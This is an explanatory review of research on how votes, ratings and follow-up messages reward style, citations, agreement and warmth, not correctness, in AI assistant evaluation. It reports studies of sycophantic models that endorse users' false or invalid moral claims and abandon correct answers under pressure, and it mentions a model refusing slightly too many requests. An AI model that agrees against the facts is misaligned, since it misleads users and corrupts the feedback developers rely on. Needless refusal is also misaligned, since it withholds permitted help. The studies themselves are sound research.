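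Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter article about the ranking, reviews votes between GPT-4o-mini and Claude. It describes GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, and says Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are not among the four style features, so style control does not remove their effect from the scores. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and to how positive the text sounds, which overlaps with the friendly tone covered in the next section.

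### How far the crowd agrees with experts

Style influences votes, but that does not show how often it leads voters to the wrong answer. Researchers have looked for signs of such errors by asking experts to judge the same pairs of answers.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared users' votes with experts' judgments on a version of the site where every model could search the web. On a sample of 100 votes, experts agreed with users 68% of the time when ties were left out, compared with 50% by chance. If every pair had one better answer, and users and experts were equally likely to pick it and made their mistakes independently, this rate would mean that each group picked it about 80% of the time. With such a small sample, the true agreement rate could be nine or more percentage points higher or lower. Some of the disagreement is also legitimate, since only the user knows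 exactly what they wanted.

Experts do not fully agree with one another either. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site for questions about scientific literature and recruited 102 published researchers, who cast 20,832 votes. When a second researcher from a closely related field judged the same pair of answers, the two agreed 82% of the time. Researchers who judged a pair again after at least two weeks gave the same verdict 94% of the time.

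The site is also open to other users, and the team reviewed 150 of their votes. The reviewers knew enough to assess 133, of which they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 (9%) wrong. They could see each vote before judging it, which probably made them more lenient than if they had voted independently.

Experts and the public may both prefer longer answers, so the agreement in these figures does not show that people are choosing the correct answer. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, tested this more directly by showing crowdworkers, experts and language models answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

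### Citations

Unlike a confident tone, a citation gives users a source they can check. If the source supports the claim, the citation is good evidence. But if users rarely open the link, a citation that does not support the claim may impress them just as much.

Miroyan and colleagues examined this with the votes on their site, where 11,650 people held about 24,000 conversations and cast about 12,000 votes in spring 2025. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into separate claims and checked whether each cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. The researchers added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry calculation, as LMSYS had done with length. Zhao and colleagues analyzed the votes on the scientific site in a similar way.

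| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (general public) | SciArena (mainly researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |
| More contradicting citations | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On Search Arena, users found supporting and irrelevant citations almost equally attractive. Between equally strong models, having one more unit of supporting citations than the other response is associated with about 57.2% of the votes, and having one more unit of irrelevant citations with about 56.7%. Many of the irrelevant citations were hard to identify as irrelevant without opening them. Some led to pages on a related subject, and others to pages that said something slightly different from the claim.

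The result is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that irrelevant citations cause users to vote for an answer. An answer that makes more points has room for more citations of every kind, and users may have liked the extra points. Even so, if users had been checking the links, the irrelevant citations should have been less attractive than the supporting ones.

Researchers on SciArena favoured supporting citations and penalized the rest. Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one group, so their results are not fully comparable with Search Arena's. The penalty could come mostly from the contradicting citations, which did not attract users on Search Arena either.

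Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes again and separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity by entropy, which depends on how evenly the citations are spread over different sources:

diversity = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of citations that go to source *i*. An answer with eight citations has a diversity of 3 if each cites a different paper, and 1 if they are split evenly between two papers.

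Researchers preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. An increase of one standard deviation in citation diversity relative to the other answer raised the chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues had found that more citations slightly helped an answer on the same site. The two analyses probably disagree because they covered different sets of votes and controlled for different variables. When diversity stays the same, additional citations often point to papers the answer has already cited, so they add clutter and little evidence.

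Hou and colleagues also studied 169 pairs of answers from another collection, ResearchQA, judged by PhD-level annotators. Some answers had mismatched references, such as a citation numbered 7 with no seventh entry in the reference list. A one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Greater diversity raised it by 11.7 points and greater length by 21.4, so even these expert readers tended to favor longer answers.

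All 169 pairs compared the same two models, and the analysis did not control for which model wrote each answer. If one model wrote longer answers with fewer mismatches and was also better in other ways, some of its general advantage would show up as an effect of length or mismatches. The SciArena analysis does not have this problem, because it covers 23 models and estimates how good each one is.

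### Why the two groups of voters differ

Researchers may be better at judging citations because they know the literature and may recognize that a paper does not show what the answer claims. But expertise cannot be the whole explanation, because *OmniScientist* (2025) describes another voting platform for scientific work, ScienceArena, where literature reviews with more citations consistently won. More selective reviews often lost even when their analysis was deeper.

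The number of citations an answer needs also seems to depend on the task. A reader can reasonably reject a literature review that cites only five papers, because it is supposed to cover the field, while someone asking about a football result needs one good source. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two sentences from Wikipedia should have a citation. People chose medical statements most often, picking them over vaguely worded sentences 76% of the time. Since people want citations more for some claims than for others, a total count cannot show whether an answer has them in the right places.

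The visibility of the error may be the best explanation. A reader can spot a missing reference without leaving the page, and readers penalized such mismatches heavily. But a reader has to open and read a web page to find out that it doesn't support a claim, and readers on Search Arena did not penalize irrelevant citations. Expertise would then matter partly because it makes more errors visible. A researcher who already knows the cited paper can recognize a false claim about it without looking it up. This would be the same pattern as in customer service, where raters penalized messages that broke off but did not notice that an order was unchanged.

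No study has yet separated these explanations, because the sites' voters, questions and answers all differ. An experimenter could show the same answers to researchers and the general public, and also show half of each group the relevant passage from the source. If visibility is the main cause, seeing the passage should make both groups penalize irrelevant citations, with a larger change among the public. Hou and colleagues recommend tools that show annotators such passages, which would be useful whatever the cause.

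Replacing the human voters with language models does not solve the problem. Hou and colleagues had four models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. None of them significantly penalized mismatched references, and three of the four favoured longer answers in both collections.

### When style is part of quality

Critics of style control can argue that good style makes an answer more useful. Someone fixing a tap can follow numbered steps more easily than the same words in one long paragraph, so a vote for the numbered steps reflects a real benefit. If developers remove every effect of formatting, the scores understate the quality of models that organize their answers well. LMSYS acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and that the calculation cannot separate the two effects. Arena, as the site is now called, gives the same warning about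 positive wording.

Several results support the critics. On Search Arena, the length coefficient was 0.156 for simple factual questions, less than half the figure for all questions, so users seem to want long answers mainly when the question calls for them. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length only until the text became repetitive. Zhao and colleagues examined why OpenAI's o3 did well with researchers and listed clear structure and fuller explanations of the cited papers among its strengths.

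But longer text can also mislead, as it did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. A detailed explanation can be worth reading and still lead readers to overestimate the chance that the answer is correct.

Developers therefore have reason to look at both scores. The ordinary score shows which model's answers people prefer as written, including any advantage from layout. The style-controlled score estimates which model's answers people would prefer if length and formatting were similar. It does not measure correctness, since voters can still respond to a confident tone, irrelevant citations or anything else the calculation leaves out.

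Developers can also remove style differences before people vote. SciArena converts all answers to plain text with a standard citation format, and its length coefficient of 0.141 is well below Chatbot Arena's 0.249, although the two platforms also have different voters and questions. Plain text prevents headings and bold text from swaying the vote, but it also hides how much they would have helped the reader. An experimenter could measure this by randomly giving people the same instructions for fixing a tap as numbered steps or as a single paragraph, then recording their ratings and whether they fixed the tap.

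## Agreement, praise and warm tone

An answer can also win approval through the way it treats the user. Researchers often group three behaviours under the word sycophancy. Agreement means taking the user's side on a claim, choice or opinion. Praise means speaking well of the user or their work. Warmth means using a friendly, caring tone. Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into one company's shares. "Yes, that makes sense" agrees with them, "You've clearly researched this company well" praises them, and "I know how much this money matters to you, and I'd advise against it" is warm without agreeing or praising.

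Anyone who uses ratings to measure quality needs to separate agreement, praise and warm tone, because they affect answers differently. Agreeing with a false claim makes an answer wrong, and praising a weak draft leaves its faults in place, but a model can correct someone warmly. If an operator changes all three at once and ratings rise, the higher ratings do not show whether the answers got better or worse.

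### What preference data reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a reward for agreement in 15,000 pairs of responses. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a collection in which crowdworkers had told the AI company Anthropic which of two responses was more helpful. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

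P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's weight, and σ is again the logistic function. The calculation initially assumes that every α is probably close to zero, so a feature gains weight only if the data support it. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as well as a neural network with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained for the purpose.

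Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors that a response would win a comparison. The effect was modest, because no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. A response that matched them would therefore beat an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time. Truthfulness also helped, so a response that endorsed a user's false belief would tend to gain from agreeing and lose from being untrue.

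Sharma and colleagues also tested that conflict directly with 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a response that persuasively agreed with the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was more plausible. The crowdworkers were reading responses to a user who held the misconception, so the agreement gave them no personal satisfaction. When they chose the false response, they probably didn't realize it was false.

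How a model words a correction also seems to matter. Anthropic scored responses for training with a program based partly on human choices. The program scored a response that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, but it usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing response.

Users are often right, so a preference for agreeing responses may partly be a preference for correct ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by using a language model to classify whether each user's claim was valid and to score each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The model's labels for whether a response had agreed inappropriately matched the majority of human annotators on 92% of 299 test items. The margin in the table is the share of pairs where people preferred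 the more agreeable response minus the share where they preferred the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | Visitors to the site | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred response was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
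| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless, because raters also favoured agreement when the user's factual claim was valid. In Chatbot Arena, however, voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user made an invalid moral claim, such as defending bad behaviour towards someone else. That result may rest on few pairs, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues required only more than 100 pairs for each result. They suggest that the three groups differed because the datasets collected different kinds of judgment from different people.

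Even a modest preference for agreement can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose users state a belief in 100 conversations and are right in 80 of them. Suppose also that they approve 80% of the answers that agree with them and 60% of those that disagree, whether or not the user is right.

| | Model that always agrees | Model that is always correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80% | 100% |
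| Approval, all conversations | 80% | 76% |
| Approval where the user is wrong | 80% | 60% |

The worse model leads by four points in overall approval. The lead comes entirely from the 20 conversations where the user was wrong, so an operator has to look at those separately to find the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend this kind of audit before training, and also recommend weighting such cases differently in the data.

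### Experiments that change how much the assistant agrees

A response that agrees with the user may also be clearer or more detailed than its rival, so preference data cannot show that users chose it because it agreed. Experimenters can test this by controlling whether responses agree with the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that did this for conflicts between people.

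In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute posted to a Reddit forum, where members had judged the writer in the wrong. They read an AI response that either sided with the writer or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

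| Effect of the agreeing version | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of response quality | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

Participants therefore gave better ratings to the version that left them less willing to apologize, make amends or change their own behaviour. They did not seem to regard its agreement as bias, since they called both versions objective or fair about equally often when describing them in their own words. The agreeing version was also less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, and participants may not have noticed this omission.

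It is less certain whether the participants were worse off. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions within minutes of the conversation, and people may apologize later anyway. Forum users had judged who was at fault in the imagined conflicts. But the researchers deliberately used ambiguous conflicts from participants' own lives, so some of those people may have had nothing to apologize for.

The experiment with people's own conflicts also had no version of the model without special instructions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included this ordinary version and three others, all using GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was told to put accuracy above agreement, point out flaws in the user's reasoning and remain respectful. The mildly sycophantic version looked for reasons why the user might be right and criticized them very gently. The strongly sycophantic version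 agreed even when the facts were against the user.

The researchers first tested how each version responded when a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer to a factual question. Then 200 people each talked with one version about three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, and rated it on five-point scales. The last two columns of the table give the adjusted difference from the objective version's rating.

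| Version | Accepted the user's framing | Correct after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20.3% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 50.5% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 58.8% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 71.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The version that best kept to the truth got the lowest ratings, but the strongly sycophantic version was rated no higher than the ordinary one. All four versions answered 53% to 54% of general-knowledge questions correctly without pressure from the user. The large differences in the third column therefore come from giving way to the user, not from differences in knowledge.

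These ratings do not show that people prefer wrong answers, because participants discussed contested policies while the accuracy test used other questions. The study had about 50 people for each version, so it could also have missed a quarter-point difference between the ordinary and sycophantic versions. Participants' confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the ordinary one. Because the topics had no agreed answer, this loss of confidence could reflect healthy doubt or discouragement.

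In a separate experiment, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Their emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and final quality did not differ significantly between versions. A language model did the grading and the emails were simple, so the experiment may have missed the value of blunt criticism.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one and with no assistant. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten of 30 decisions common in economics experiments, such as how to divide money between savings and shares or how much tax a person owes. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then chatted with the ordinary model, chatted with the sycophantic one or went straight to their final choice. The sycophantic model had one extra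 instruction, to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

The instruction raised the average share of considerations that supported the participant's leaning from 62% with the ordinary model to 77% with the more sycophantic one. Participants nevertheless found the more sycophantic model slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, although this last difference could easily be due to chance. Participants could tell models apart in other ways, since they rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points.

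The ordinary model also helped with decisions that had a correct answer, reducing participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic model appeared to reduce errors by less, though not every analysis found a clear difference, and it made participants more certain of their choices. Participants were therefore right to rate it as less useful, but the drop of 0.07 points is so small that an operator with a few hundred ratings would probably miss it.

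### Where approval stops rising

Sycophancy raises ratings in one experiment, makes no difference in another and slightly lowers them in a third. Most of this apparent conflict arises because the comparisons have different starting points.

| Experiment | Change in the assistant | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, own conflict | From condemning the user to endorsing them | Quality +0.46 (7-point scale) |
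| Naveed and Fain | From objective to ordinary | Satisfaction +0.64 (5-point scale) |
| Naveed and Fain | From ordinary to strongly sycophantic | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | From ordinary to more sycophantic | Usefulness −0.07 (5-point scale) |

Ordinary models already agree with users often. On three sets of opinion questions, the ordinary version of the model in Naveed and Fain's study sided with the user 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found that every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The agreeing model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so their result is best read as comparing a typical assistant with a harshly critical one.

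The choice of baseline also explains why one study reports harm and another reports benefit. An ordinary assistant can be better than no advice and still worse than a candid adviser. Cheng and colleagues had no group that thought about the conflict without AI, so their experiment cannot show whether a typical assistant makes people less willing to apologize than they would be on their own.

All four rows fit the simple hypothesis that approval rises with agreement up to a level that users like, then levels off or falls. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to this level. Near a peak, even a large change in agreement has little effect on approval. Suppose users like 70% agreement best, and approval falls with the square of the distance from that level. Raising agreement from 20% to 70% then gains 50² = 2,500 units of approval, while raising it further to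 90% loses only 20² = 400.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before discussing a topic with one another. Their trust in the chatbot averaged 4.56 when it opposed their view, 5.17 when it reinforced it and 5.49 when it was balanced. They trusted both the reinforcing and the balanced chatbot significantly more than the opposing one. The difference between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots may be due to chance, but a chatbot clearly did not have to agree with people to score high. People may mainly mark down chatbots that oppose them, in which case an assistant that presents both sides would lose little approval.

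The evidence that approval levels off is better than the evidence that it falls. Only Conlon and Schwardmann found a decline, and it was tiny. Their participants used both kinds of model within an hour, so they could notice when one agreed too readily, whereas participants in the other experiments used only one version. Ratings can also level off because they are already near the top of the scale. The strongly sycophantic version in Naveed and Fain's study averaged 4.47 out of 5 for respect. This does not explain Conlon and Schwardmann's result, because their usefulness ratings averaged only 3.52.

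The preferred level probably depends on the task too. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right figure and gains little from an assistant that only confirms a guess, while someone describing a quarrel with a sister has their self-image at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity or ego is involved. The strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena fits this explanation, although the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF showed little such preference.

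Users will not necessarily reject a further increase in sycophancy. In OpenAI's A/B tests in April 2025, users appeared to prefer an update that turned out to be markedly more sycophantic. To find the level of agreement users like most, an experimenter would need to vary agreement in many small steps on the same task while holding tone and the amount of information constant. The four versions in Naveed and Fain's study come closest to this design, but their instructions changed tone and agreement together.

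### Separating tone from agreement

The objective version may have lost points because it disagreed or because of its tone when it disagreed. Naveed and Fain say their design cannot separate the two. The difference matters to developers because they can fix the problem without making the model less accurate only if tone was the cause.

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), a thousand participants spent three to five minutes discussing a controversial topic with a version of GPT-5. The researchers randomly and independently assigned the model a position for or against and an extroverted or introverted personality. Participants considered a model that shared their opinion more trustworthy, competent, persuasive and warm. A similar personality made little or no difference, and introverted participants even gave the introverted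 model lower ratings for trust and competence.

The experiment shows that people consider a model warmer because it agrees with them. It does not show that tone is unimportant, since extroversion is not the same as warmth. Users' ratings of an assistant's warmth will therefore partly measure how often it agreed with them. To separate tone from agreement, researchers have to control the tone themselves or have the text rated by people who do not hold the opinion it agrees with.

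In their experiment with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues wrote each response in two styles, one machine-like and one like a close friend's, with phrases such as "I'm here for you". The friendly style did not change how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. But agreement raised their intention to return to the model by about half a point less on the seven-point scale when the response was friendly than when it was machine-like, though the uncertainty range for this difference extends almost to zero. One possible reason is that people mind criticism less when it sounds as if it comes from a friend.

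There is less evidence on praise by itself. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) on attitudes to self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery increased trust. In their own data, flattery was the least useful of three measures for predicting how a conversation affected people's choices, and the share of supporting arguments was the most useful. Both results suggest that people respond more to the side an assistant takes than to its compliments.

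Ordinary models may also already give about as much praise as they can. Naveed and Fain asked each version for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a statement that the user really liked the piece. Excluding ties, the statement made the ordinary version's feedback more positive 94.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the strongly sycophantic version and 65.2% for the objective one. This could be another reason the strongly sycophantic version received no extra approval, if participants in the discussions valued praise more than agreement on every point.

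Warm behaviour does not always raise ratings. In *CompanionSim* (2026), 628 people in the United States rated chatbots slightly less likable and less trustworthy when the chatbots behaved like companions. Claims about a relationship with the user consistently lowered the scores. Such claims go well beyond a friendly tone, and people who did not ask for a companion may find them intrusive. Invalidating the user also made chatbots less likable, which fits the idea that people dislike opposition.

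In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who used a chatbot to search for information agreed with its wrong answers more when those answers were warm. A user who accepts a wrong answer has no reason to give it a thumbs-down, so a warmer model could keep its ratings while making the same number of mistakes.

### Whether training for warmth lowers accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that changing a model's tone may also change the content of its answers. They took 1,617 real conversations, had the assistant's messages rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content, and trained five models on the result. They then compared each model with its original version on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

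The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the difference grew to 11 points, so training for warmth also made the models more likely to agree with the user. In a separate comparison, the difference was 6.8 points for plain questions and 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. Sad people may be especially likely to appreciate a warm answer, which would make their ratings a poor guide to its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues did not collect ratings, so this is a conjecture.

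Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers needed to show that warmth was the cause. They trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Instructing models to be warm, without further training, also increased errors, but less consistently.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that this comparison left out an important control. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source, with either the original responses or warm rewrites. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the tests.

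| Test and model | Before training | Original responses | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods, Llama | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Common falsehoods, Qwen | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Common falsehoods, DeepSeek | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| Trivia, Llama | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Trivia, Qwen | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Trivia, DeepSeek | 49 | 35 | 44 |

Training on the original responses usually lowered scores at least as much as training on the warm rewrites. Llama and Qwen each lost four more points with the warm rewrites only on trivia, and DeepSeek lost fewer points with the warm rewrites than with the originals. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the loss comes from training on chat logs that have little in common with the test questions.

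This does not explain why the cold models did not get worse. The two groups used different models and amounts of data, and the cold responses were rewrites while the control responses were the originals. Rewriting may have improved the text in ways unrelated to tone. A fair test would use the same models and compare warm, cold and neutral rewrites made by the same program.

Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth does have a drawback when a model uses it everywhere. They made two versions of a smaller set of training examples that resembled the tests. One used a warm tone throughout, while the other matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when the user was wrong and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, training on the warm version lowered all three models'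 scores, by 9 to 23 points. Training on the matched version lowered two models' scores by 6 and 8 points and raised the third's by 20. The test has only 125 questions, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain.

Matching the tone also made Llama less likely to side with users on a sycophancy test, though it still resisted their views in only 9.6% of answers, up from 3.7%. Warm training left the share at 3.7%.

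## What the user's next message reveals

A rating gives a developer one number, but a user's next message can show what was wrong with the response. For example, a user who asks for a chart and then writes "the y-axis has no label" has identified the problem without filling in a feedback form. However, users can send the same message after a good answer or a bad one, so the message alone may not show how good the answer was.

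### Two readings of the same message

| Next message | Straightforward reading | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks or praise | The answer helped | The user believed a wrong answer, or was only being polite |
| Correction | The answer contained an error, and the user has supplied the right version | The user is mistaken |
| Complaint | The answer failed | The answer was right but unwelcome |
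| Rephrased request | The answer missed the point | Reading the answer helped the user work out what they wanted |
| Request for more | The answer left something out | The answer was good enough to build on |
| New topic | The user got what they needed | The user gave up |

Thanks are weak evidence of correctness, since users also thank an assistant for wrong answers they believe. Developers learn more from a correction, especially if the user has run the assistant's code and pasted in the error message. But a developer who treated every correction as true would strengthen assistants' tendency to give in to users who are wrong.

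Rephrased requests are harder to interpret. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for separating failures from refinements. Let *V*(*x*) be the set of responses that fully satisfy the original request *x*, and *V*(*x*; *c*) the subset that also have some property *c* the user mentions afterwards.

- If *V*(*x*; *c*) = *V*(*x*), every satisfactory response already had the property, so an answer without it failed. This is a fix.
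- If *V*(*x*; *c*) is smaller than *V*(*x*) but not empty, the answer could have been satisfactory without the property. This is a refinement.
- If the message is unrelated, unclear or in conflict with the request, it gives no reliable guidance on how to improve the answer.

One message can contain fixes, refinements and new tasks. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user corrects a fact and insists on a length limit (both fixes), asks for a kitchen analogy (a refinement) and requests an unrelated poem (a new task).

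Refinements seem to be common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a language model to classify whether real negative feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9% of cases as applying to everyone, and a human reviewer considered 86.1% of a sample of its classifications correct. About half of the apparent complaints therefore gave no reason to change the answer for other users.

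Users may also contradict an earlier requirement without saying they have changed their minds. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes tests in which language models tended to classify such messages as normal dialogue. A program that misses the change may judge later answers by a requirement the user has dropped.

A message's position in the conversation can help us interpret it. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted the messages in 378 programming conversations into 11 kinds, including requests for new features, requests to fix bugs and challenges to the previous answer. A request for a new feature often means that the existing code works well enough to extend. But satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer and users devoted more of their messages to correcting errors, so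 a late request is more likely to be an attempt to fix errors.

None of these studies counts how often each kind of message follows a correct answer, which a developer would need to know. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and users correct the assistant after 3 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Then 75% of the corrected answers are wrong, compared with 30% of all answers, so a correction is strong evidence of an error. But 21 of the other 88 answers (24%) are also wrong, so the lack of a correction is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

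### How much feedback conversations contain

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. A message counted as feedback if it praised the answer, rephrased the request, pointed out an error, with or without correcting it, or asked for something the answer had left out. The table leaves out one faulty conversation.

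| User's message | LMSYS: contained feedback | WildChat: contained feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

More than half of the messages at every stage contained feedback, but positive feedback was rare. Two annotators agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

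These shares do not mean that most answers were bad. The definition counts "Could you label the y-axis?" as negative feedback, although the user may have been happy with the rest of the chart. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier set in which other researchers had already found feedback, so they are not a random sample. The WildChat conversations were sampled randomly, but there are only 34 of them. Users who were satisfied early also had little reason to write a fifth message.

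To study what led to praise and complaints, Liu and colleagues had a language model find feedback in many more conversations. For each collection, they then compared 1,000 requests that led to praise with 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 random ones. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others.

Another score measured how specific, complex and well-formed the requests were. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise scored highest on average, perhaps because users praised good answers to demanding questions. In LMSYS, they scored lowest. The researchers read these LMSYS requests and found many attempts at "jailbreaking", where a user tries to get a model to break its safety rules. These users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A developer who trained on praise from LMSYS would partly reward the model for complying with improper requests.

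Refusals do not explain the complaints. Fewer than 3% of responses were refusals in either collection, and the share was about the same whether users then praised the response or complained about it.

### How reading errors add up

Developers cannot read millions of conversations themselves, so they use programs to find the feedback. The detector in Liu and colleagues' study was GPT-4o-mini with instructions and a few examples. On the fully labelled conversations it had a precision of 61.1%, meaning that 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Its recall was 35.9%, meaning that it found 35.9% of the messages with feedback. Applied to 1,000 messages of which 500 contain feedback, these rates give the following result:

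| | Contains feedback | No feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 114 | 294 |
| Not flagged | 320 | 386 | 706 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The developer now has 294 messages, of which 180 are real feedback. If 47.9% of that feedback should apply to all users, as in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 86 messages remain. If users are factually right in four out of five of those, 69 remain, which is less than a quarter of the messages the detector flagged.

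The example probably makes the detector look better than it is. In the labelled conversations, 271 of the 327 follow-up messages contained feedback. If the test covered all of them, a program that flagged messages at random would have been correct for about 83% of the messages it flagged.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a newer model should do better at recognizing open feedback. The newer figures measure how well detectors can tell whether the user was dissatisfied, which is harder. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT responses that dissatisfied them. The detectors had to find the user messages that came straight after such a response, which made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages. The scores are the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision as it flags more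 messages. Random guessing would score 17.8%.

| Detector | Assistant's response only | User's message only | Both | User's message and their previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.1, two examples | 18.9 | 26.1 | 20.7 | 26.0 |
| BERT-small, trained on the task | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| Outlier detector | 26.2 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

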